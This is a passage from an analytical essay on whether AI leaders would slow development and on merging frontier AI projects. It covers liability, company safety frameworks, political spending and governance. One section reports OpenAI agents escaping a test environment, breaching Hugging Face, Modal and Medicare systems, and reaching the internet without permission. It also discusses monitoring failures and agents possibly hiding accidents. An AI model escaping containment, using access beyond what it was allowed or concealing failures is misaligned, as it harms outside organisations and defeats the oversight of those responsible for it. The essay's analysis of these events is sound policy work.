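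Slow courts are a bigger problem when technology changes quickly. If AI capabilities doubled every six months, they would grow 64-fold in three years, roughly the time from the states' complaint to the settlement. By then, the company would have long since replaced the system the court was judging.

But the settlement also gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will oversee compliance, and California's attorney general expects the main changes within months. New Mexico, which sued separately, won a ruling that Meta had created a "public nuisance" similar to air pollution, and Fortune (2026) puts the state's total award at about $942 million. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over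 Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). So courts can deal with externalities and order a company to change its conduct once the harm has lasted long enough for someone to prove it.

If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) said of the new protections that "we cannot do it alone" and asked TikTok and YouTube to adopt them too. Less than three weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that AI laboratories don't need to coordinate. A teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok, while someone who chooses a careful AI agent benefits from its care, so Zuckerberg could argue that the cases differ. But Meta's care does not protect a stranger from another company's agent.

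### The accidents of 2026

By the time Zuckerberg wrote that post, OpenAI's agents had already harmed several outside organizations. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the breach of Hugging Face originated in an internal test on 7 May (Fortune, 2026). In early July, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised one of its own systems. It believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but two days later the agents were coordinating again, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). They entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July.

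Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had escaped their closed test environment and hundreds took part in the attack. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs.

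OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. When it announced this in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

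The Medicare breach came to light between the two pauses. Coker dates it to June, and AsiaOne to 18 July. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told Australia on 10 September in an email to a government department's general address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. He ordered an inquiry into whether OpenAI committed a crime and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach.

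| Accident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | from 9 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare breach | June or 18 July | August | 10 September |
| Contact with a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September |

The pauses partly support Zuckerberg's argument. OpenAI stopped work twice, to its own disadvantage, without waiting for any rival to agree. But it stopped only after its agents had escaped, and the first pause did not prevent the next escape.

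### Poor engineering or limited foresight

One explanation of these accidents is poor engineering, which each company can fix for itself. LeCun blames badly designed test environments. This view fits Huang's advice to fix a faulty product before releasing it. OpenAI has admitted to some ordinary gaps. Before August, it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It also attributed the September escape to a gap in its controls over network restrictions.

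The other explanation is that companies cannot see the limits of their own systems. In early July, OpenAI wrongly thought it had solved the problem. It did not connect its own test with the attack on Hugging Face until it contacted Hugging Face about another part of its investigation. Its August improvements failed about a month after it announced them. Kahn adds that a research firm, Transluce AI, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented on that finding.

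If poor engineering causes accidents, they should become rarer and milder as companies fix the flaws, even while their models improve, and companies that spend more on security should have fewer accidents. The chatbot incident fits this prediction fairly well. In July, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. In September, a single agent sent some queries, and OpenAI stopped its work the same day.

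If companies lack foresight, each more capable generation of models should bring new kinds of accident. Safeguards that contained one model would fail with the next, and outsiders would often discover the failure first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives some reason to expect this, saying that rigorous safety arguments of the kind used in aviation are difficult for AI because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had also concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain its strongest models.

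The dates in the table don't settle the question, because they cover only accidents that somebody noticed. A company might seem to be detecting accidents faster while its more capable agents were hiding some of them better. Better evidence would be whether the controls that contained one generation of agents also contain a much stronger one, and how many faults outside testers find that the company's staff missed.

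So far, OpenAI seems able to close the gaps it knows about, but not to find them all before its agents do. Almost any accident looks like a simple engineering mistake once investigators know which control failed, even if the company could not have identified that control in advance.

This matters for Zuckerberg's argument because incentives affect only how a company handles the dangers it knows about. In the insurance example, suppose the company were liable for the full $500 billion of harm, but it and its insurer believed the chance of an accident was 0.1 percent when it was really 2 percent. Halving the risk would then seem to save only $250 million, so the company would reject the $1 billion precaution despite being fully liable.

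### A developer whose customers cannot leave

Without rivals, customers would lose much of their power to punish a careless company. Suppose an agent is worth $100 a month to its users and costs them $60, and a fault lowers its value to $80. Customers would leave if a competitor sold an agent without the fault at the same price, but with no competitor they would stay, because the faulty agent is still worth more than they pay.

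The sole developer would still have some reason to repair the fault. If it had been charging the full $100, it would have to cut the price to $80 to keep its customers, losing $20 a month on each. That is less than losing all $60 from each customer, but perhaps enough to make it repair the fault. None of this would help the strangers an agent harms, since customers put little pressure on a company on their behalf, whether or not it has rivals.

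A sole developer would still face liability and damage to its reputation, however, and in some respects victims would find it easier to sue. Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agent had attacked it, but if only one company had developed such agents, it could have guessed at once. A merged company would also have more to lose. If four companies like the one in Shavell's problem merged into one worth $200 billion, the $1 billion precaution would save the new company $2 billion on average, so the company would take the precaution. A sole developer would still need to recruit researchers and keep the goodwill of legislators, and a serious accident would make both harder.

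But these safeguards are weaker if the developer becomes too important to punish. A government that depended on one company for its AI might hesitate to let a court bankrupt it or shut it down. If the federal government ran the project itself, American law would let victims sue it only in limited circumstances.

Reputation also depends on people finding out what went wrong. Hugging Face told the public about the July breach before OpenAI did, so a company can learn of its own failures from outsiders who are not direct competitors. A sole developer could still have such outsiders but would have less reason to invite them in.

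In a separate lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General blames harms to ChatGPT's users on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". Without rivals, there would be no race, but OpenAI could still have the financial motive.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to act before a catastrophe happens by stopping all five from developing or deploying new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a California law against unfair competition. The plaintiffs say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. They also say they had to divert their own money and staff from other work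 to deal with these dangers.

Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, since it would not depend on what a company could pay after an accident. It would also stop five competitors at once, so none could gain on the others by ignoring a voluntary agreement. But it would not bind Chinese laboratories, and judges may be reluctant to halt a whole industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet.

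The complaint cites the companies' own statements that AI could destroy humanity, which gives their leaders a legal reason to be less frank about the dangers. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Companies also have a legal reason not to report accidents, because disclosing a breach gives evidence to people who may sue them. In aviation, American regulators partly solve this problem by generally not penalizing pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI developers could protect prompt reporting while still letting victims claim compensation.

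## How far the leaders' conduct matches their words

Zuckerberg and Huang both think a company should hold back a model it considers unsafe, whatever its rivals do. A leader who says this gives up nothing until his company has such a model. Outsiders can learn more from the rules a company writes for itself, the agreements it signs or refuses, and the causes it funds.

### When Meta would stop developing a model

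The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four that joined later, also promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Meta, Nvidia and xAI were among the twelve, but Zhipu was not.

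Meta (2025) set out three levels of risk in its first policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, and Meta could not reduce the danger. The instruction for a critical model was "Stop development"; for a model one level down, it was "Do not release".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has replaced that policy. CalcSnippets' *Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign* connects the update with a post Meta published on 8 April 2026. The new instructions are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", but the change is smaller than it looks. Meta could already resume work under the old rules once it had found adequate safeguards, and under the new ones it may continue only if safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level. The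 summary table, however, requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

In other respects the new rules are stricter. They cover loss of control over AI as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In one listed scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. This is close to what Amodei fears from recursive self-improvement. If Meta applied this rule literally, its own research could oblige it to slow down even if no competitor had agreed to do the same.

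Rivals' releases also matter less under Meta's new rules. Under the old test, a model could not "uniquely enable" an attack if a competitor had already released an equally useful model, so the test became easier to pass as other companies released more dangerous models. In most cases Meta now asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, compared with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. OpenAI, by contrast, reserved the right in its 2025 framework to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

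The main weakness is that Meta polices itself. Its chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk assigns each model's risk level and approves its release, and Meta promises to secure a critical model's weights only as far as is "commercially practicable". SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. That is a very small sum for Meta, but a law that enforces a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less, which may be part of why Meta dropped the words "Stop development".

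### A code refused and an accord signed

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help makers of general-purpose AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Companies that accept the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Meta makes almost the same promise in its own framework, so its refusal to sign does not mean it rejects the principle. It could also have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta most likely wanted to make the promise on its own terms, without European officials assessing whether it had kept it. That fits Zuckerberg's later view that each company should set its own pace.

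Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because President Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

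On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

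None of these steps limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete.

Zuckerberg and Huang softened their positions slightly, though neither agreed to a common pace. Zuckerberg said in September that the industry needed no coordination, but by the end of the month he had agreed to meet his rivals regularly to set safety standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that at the White House he stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang, who had argued at Dreamforce for relying on markets and existing law, accepted an outside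 auditor.

Their signatures are weak evidence of conviction, however, because refusing would have had consequences. Nvidia needs the administration's permission to export its best chips, and no chief executive wants to be the one who refuses to sign a safety pledge in front of the president. Better evidence will come from how thorough the auditors are and what the companies do if an auditor finds a serious fault.

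### Money against state AI laws

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, says it wants one national AI law instead of many state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz more bluntly, as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

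Election filings show that Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future about $25 million in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz gave about as much. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations by AI developers, executives and investors before the November elections, but that total includes Anthropic's money, so it does not measure opposition to regulation.

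The super PACs spent less than their donors gave. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the cryptocurrency and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million, including $170 million by crypto. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

Much of that money went into the congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill on AI safety. Sledge (2026) analyzed the election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June. Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Most of the Republicans whom AI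 super PACs backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The campaign against Bores is more informative than the totals, because super PACs often support candidates who would win anyway. His bill would have required every large developer doing business in New York to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, so no American company would have lost ground to another by complying. Leaders who object only to acting alone should therefore find such a law easier to accept than a voluntary promise, and those who pay to defeat its author presumably have some other objection. They may worry about China, or about the cost of following many different state laws, a cost that even a company with no rivals would bear.

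Brockman's position is particularly awkward because he helped pay for a campaign against a legislator, and then in November 2026 he and Altman proposed limits for every frontier developer that were much stricter than that legislator's bill. These positions could be consistent if he objects only to state rules. If Congress takes up a law like the one Amodei has outlined, we will see whether Leading the Future supports it.

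### Who would gain from a slowdown

A company that is behind has the most to lose from a freeze, because it would be stuck with a weaker product. Critics say this of Meta. Companies that sell chips have reason to dislike any slowdown that reduces demand for computing power. Nvidia also gains when AI models spread widely, since everyone who runs one needs processors. In July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Meta, signed a letter defending open-weight models while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* points out that all the model developers that signed already publish weights.

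Critics of the leading companies make the opposite charge. LeCun has accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers to stay in control, and Chinese commentators say that the leading American companies want to make a temporary advantage permanent. Sacks called the September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to protect itself. Global Times adds that Amodei's essay appeared the day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Zhang Xiaorong, the technology analyst, told the newspaper that the company could use a slowdown to pass off weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

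The same article lists Anthropic's contracts for computing power as a sign that it does not intend to slow down. They include $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. The contracts would also make a slowdown expensive for Anthropic, which must pay its suppliers whether or not new models bring in new revenue. Anthropic could therefore be said to have an interest in a slowdown because of its lead, and an interest in avoiding one because of these contracts.

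When a leader's company benefits from a statement, the statement is weaker evidence of what the leader believes, but it is still evidence. Suppose we think the head of a trailing company is as likely as not to believe that a slowdown is unnecessary. A leader who believes it has a 90 percent chance of saying so, and one who doesn't has a 60 percent chance, because saying so suits the company. Hearing the statement then raises the probability that the leader believes it from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If the leader had nothing to gain, and the chance of an insincere statement were only 10 percent, the probability would rise to 90 percent.

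A leader's financial interest can also come from his beliefs. LeCun started AMI Labs because he already thought language models were a dead end, so the company's need for investors does not explain why he thinks so. A chief executive can be sincere and still wrong, since people find it easy to believe what is good for their business. Huang's claim that safety is an engineering problem therefore has to be judged on engineering evidence.

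### Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg change course

Musk is the usual example of a leader who called for a pause but started an AI company anyway. He registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. He signed the letter, and announced xAI that July. The pause would have suited a newcomer that did not yet have such a model. At the launch, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but did not think that was realistic. His conduct is consistent with that statement, since nobody else paused either.

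In September 2026 Musk replied to Amodei's essay within hours, writing "Dario is right". By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, which receives about $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, according to Global Times. Musk therefore competes with Anthropic and also profits from its growth. His record could mean that he fears AI but will not leave it to others, or that he favors a pause when he is behind. Only the first would give him a reason to slow down if his rivals disappeared.

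Altman has changed direction more than once. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he supported a slower pace, and in November he proposed OpenAI's capability thresholds. If a government enforced those thresholds, they would work much like the approvals he had rejected.

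Altman also said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. The delay cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make its AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

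Even so, Altman's reason for the delay would still apply to a company without rivals. He evidently thinks public shareholders could make it harder to put safety first, and shareholders want growth whether or not the company has competitors.

Zuckerberg's position on open models has changed. In April 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a change in their abilities made doing so irresponsible. In its 2025 framework, Meta still said it intended "to continue to openly release models". That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In the same part of its new framework, Meta still lists sharing weights among the benefits of openness but no longer says it intends to continue releasing models openly.

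Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best models to itself, because competitors can build on whatever it gives away. But Zuckerberg stated the exception when Meta's strategy was still to give models away, so he did not invent it later as an excuse. In this case he has been more cautious than his theory recommends, since he has warned about laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves.

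### Costly acts, binding rules and early answers

An act is good evidence of what a leader believes if someone with different beliefs would have been unlikely to do it. Suppose a leader who fears the danger has a 30 percent chance in a given year of delaying a model when the delay hurts the company, while one who doesn't has a 3 percent chance. If we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is afraid, a delay raises that to 91 percent. If the delay does the company little harm and brings good publicity, the unafraid leader might have a 20 percent chance of ordering it, and a delay would raise the probability only to 60 percent. In the first case, a year without a delay lowers the probability only to 42 percent, because most worried leaders would not have delayed either.

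The postponement of Muse, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay all set the companies back, though outsiders cannot say how much. They are also useful for guessing what the companies would do without rivals, because a company that waits for safety reasons while competitors gain on it should be at least as willing to wait when it has none. This doesn't follow if the company waited because of bad publicity or government pressure, and OpenAI was facing plenty of both by September.

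Binding rules are better evidence of future conduct, because a leader who accepts one can't freely change course later. The White House Accord is weak by this standard, and Meta's framework is only slightly stronger, since Meta can rewrite it. Meta refused the European code, which would have been a firmer commitment. Whether rules are binding would matter most for a company with no rivals, because its customers could not move to a more careful developer if it quietly relaxed its own rules.

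Statements that leaders made before they had anything to gain committed them to nothing, but at least their present interests did not shape those statements. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded ten months later, so he cannot have been advertising its models. LeCun argued in 2019 that machines need not have a drive to dominate anyone, six years before he had a company of his own to finance, though he was already working for Meta. But both men were writing about the danger, and neither said what he would do if he headed the only developer.

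No one is in that position yet, so an answer given now would still be early. Once merger negotiations began, each leader who hoped to run the merged organization would have a strong reason to promise caution.

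## What these views mean for merging the leading projects

Most people who propose merging the leading AI projects want to free developers from competition so that they can slow down. OpenAI made an early offer of this kind in its 2018 Charter, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

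OpenAI would thus stop competing just when winning was worth most. But it would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and the promise does not apply if OpenAI gets close first. The promise may also have lapsed. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the promise, though the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

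### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026, presents a more detailed plan modeled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four essential to making advanced chips: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could not train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not automate AI research.

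The aim is at least a short monopoly, which would give the project "breathing space" to slow down while AI systems are improving themselves. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The best argument for such a merger is that it would let the members pause for longer before a rival caught up. Imagine three laboratories one month apart, with the nearest outsider nine months behind the first. The leader can pause for only a month before the second laboratory catches up. If the three merged, they could pause for nine months, or longer if combining their chips had first increased their lead. They could also wait to pause until they had a system strong enough to learn from, which is when Amodei and Bostrom expect safety research to achieve most. And they would have one set of model weights to protect from theft instead of three.

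All this lets the project's director slow down, but the director must also want to. Of the three invented leaders compared earlier, only A wanted to slow down. Los Alamos kept building the bomb even after Germany was no longer a rival.

Politics could also keep a project from using its lead to slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government that merged its laboratories to beat China might find it harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. China might also merge its own laboratories in response, and then the lead might not grow at all.

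Some supporters of a single project want it for speed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. People who set up a project for that purpose would be unlikely to choose a director who wanted to pause. The paper also warns that an insufficiently cautious project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

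### Who would end up in charge

Merging the leading projects could put a leader who rejects slowing down in charge, even if most of the leaders would use a monopoly to slow down. In a hypothetical group of five leaders, four would slow down and one would not. If each is equally likely to end up in charge, the chance of getting the one who rejects slowing is 20 percent. But if speed helps companies win, that leader may be twice as likely to end up in charge as each of the others, which would raise the chance to 2 / (2 + 4), or one in three. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

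A small advantage can add up if the companies drop out one at a time. Suppose that at each stage the fast company is only half as likely to fail as each remaining rival. Its chance of outlasting all four is

8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 41%.

Rejecting a slowdown could also make a company less likely to win. Zuckerberg thinks customers will desert careless developers, and a bad accident could bankrupt a hasty company or lead a government to close it. If the leader who rejects slowing down were half as likely to win as each of the others, that leader's chance of winning would be 11 percent.

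A negotiated merger could select for caution much more strongly, because the companies would have to agree on who should run the merged project. Suppose each of the other four leaders independently has an even chance of vetoing the fast leader, and they never veto one another. The fast leader then avoids a veto one time in 16. If the group picks at random among the acceptable candidates, the fast leader's overall chance of being chosen is a little over 1 percent.

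Leaders who reject slowing down have the least reason to join a merger. If one stayed out, a merger of the other four would still face a rival, and its director would have less time to spare than planned. That leader could instead demand the top job as a condition of joining, and the more the others feared a race, the more tempted they would be to agree.

Promises to step aside, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, raise a similar problem, since a company that sees no danger is unlikely to make one. If one of the four cautious companies stopped, the fast leader's chance of winning would rise from 20 to 25 percent. If that company instead joined another cautious one, and their combined chance stayed the same, the fast leader's chance would remain 20 percent. Stepping aside therefore reduces the danger only if the merged project has a better chance than the two companies had in total, for example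 because it has enough chips to train a model that neither could train alone.

### How much depends on one person

The director's views matter less if other people can overrule or replace the director. At Meta, nobody can outvote Zuckerberg, who held 60.8 percent of the votes as of 1 April, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He controls only about 13.5 percent of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, while most investors' shares carry one.

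On these figures, Meta could buy a company worth almost half as much as itself, paying entirely in ordinary shares, and Zuckerberg would still have just over half the votes. Shareholders rejected outside investors' proposals at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). One proposal concerned this share structure, and Zuckerberg could have defeated it with his votes alone.

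Zuckerberg can also decide who sits on Meta's board, which weakens his plan to let independent directors approve the company's safety criteria. Meta counts Andreessen as independent, though he thinks any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and he sits on the board's risk and strategy committee. But Zuckerberg's voting majority also means that impatient investors couldn't remove him if he decided to stop for two years.

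Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can select and remove some of its directors. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. A board majority can normally replace a chief executive, so the trust could in principle have Amodei removed if he rushed, or protect him from investors if he slowed down.

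The extent of that protection is less certain. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has not published enough detail to show otherwise. The trustees also need to know about a decision before they can respond to it. They have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But the decision to start a dangerous training run might never reach the board, so the trustees might not be notified.

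OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a foundation still helps run it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the nonprofit gave up almost three-quarters of its control in the company's restructuring. That describes its ownership share better than its formal powers. Under the October 2025 terms, the foundation kept about 26 percent of the company but could still appoint and remove its directors, and the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. However, Altman and most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was not very independent of the company.

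Formal power also failed when the nonprofit's board used it. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Consolidation into a single developer might strengthen a board, and so make a leader easier to restrain, because employees who wanted to keep building frontier models would have nowhere else to go.

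A state-run project would depend on the head of government. In the United States that is now President Trump, who in September called the concern about AI a hoax. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so a president could presumably reorganize or ignore it. Voters can replace a president, though only every four years, while Meta's other shareholders cannot replace Zuckerberg.

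### Concentrated control as the danger

Zuckerberg and LeCun would object to merging the leading projects, even with a cautious person in charge. Zuckerberg thinks a lone superintelligent system is dangerous because no other system could check it, and LeCun fears that people everywhere will get their information from a few companies. Altman says something similar, though he also wants common limits. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and saying that the only solution is for "no one to have the ring."

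Forethought similarly concluded in a 2024 note that the effects of a single Western project were very unclear but probably bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival laboratories have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. Without them, someone inside the project could more easily train an AI system to be secretly loyal to one person. The government would also work more closely with a single project than with several, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

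One way to limit the damage would be to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. People could then choose among assistants, which would partly address LeCun's concern, although the assistants would all share one underlying model. But this competition would last only as long as the project's managers allowed it. Forethought asks what would stop a project with huge power from ignoring such checks.

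Whether this objection defeats the case for merging depends on the size of two risks. Let *q* be the chance that the director is willing to slow down, *a* the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *b* the extra risk from concentrating power. The merger lowers the total risk if

*qa* > *b*.

If slowing down would cut the risk by 8 percentage points, and four of the five leaders are willing and all five are equally likely to take charge, merging is worthwhile as long as *b* is below 6.4 points. If the unwilling leader is twice as likely to take charge as each of the others, *q*, the chance that a willing leader takes charge, falls from 80 to 67 percent, and the limit on *b* falls to 5.3 points. A moderate bias toward leaders who reject slowing down therefore does not by itself rule out merging, but it makes the answer depend more on *b*, which nobody knows how to measure.

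The formula also assumes that an unwilling director is no more dangerous without rivals than with them. Zuckerberg would dispute this.

### Legal limits on whoever leads

A law could limit the pace of development whatever the director wanted, and some leaders already accept part of this idea. By July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted independent testing of models before release and a single body that could set standards and restrict access, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. But testing before release does not limit what a company trains and uses internally, and a sole developer would have little commercial reason to release its best model quickly.

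A law to limit the pace of AI development would need a threshold that inspectors can measure and that falls as training becomes more efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁷-calculation model two years from now with a ninth of the computing power, well under Forethought's threshold. The law would also need penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. The $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 is too low, but the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $6 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

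Industry self-regulation would work less well after a merger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to create a standards body based on an idea from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It supervises thousands of firms, and a government agency supervises it. If there were only one AI developer, a self-regulatory body would depend for money on the only company it supervised.

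The best time to pass a strict law is probably before a merger or as a condition of one, because the government would have much less bargaining power afterwards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes laboratories' fear that even working together on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. Merging would raise far greater antitrust problems, so the companies would almost certainly need the government's permission, and the government could refuse it unless they accepted binding limits.

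### An outside authority that can stop training

A law can set limits in advance, but somebody may also need to stop a particular training run at short notice. Even Huang, who rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, accepts this in principle. He said that if AI companies can't contain their models, "we have to shut the labs down" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*). Huang did not think this had happened, yet thousands of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment two months before he spoke. It therefore matters a lot who decides whether a company has lost control.

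An outside authority would need the legal power to stop training, live information about the developer's work, and staff who could understand it. Such an authority could greatly reduce the risk of a dangerous training run. For example, if there is a one-in-three chance that the surviving leader rejects slowing, and the authority would stop that leader's dangerous runs three times out of four, the chance that a dangerous run goes ahead falls to about one in 12.

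The authority would also need to be independent of the project. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after critics had complained for years that promoting the industry interfered with regulating it. A state-run AI project would have a similar conflict if the same officials ran it and decided when to stop it.

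Governments have shown they can act quickly. Axios counted two occasions within five weeks in the summer of 2026 when Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models. But a president who can impose such restrictions at will can also lift them, so relying on them still means depending on one person's views.

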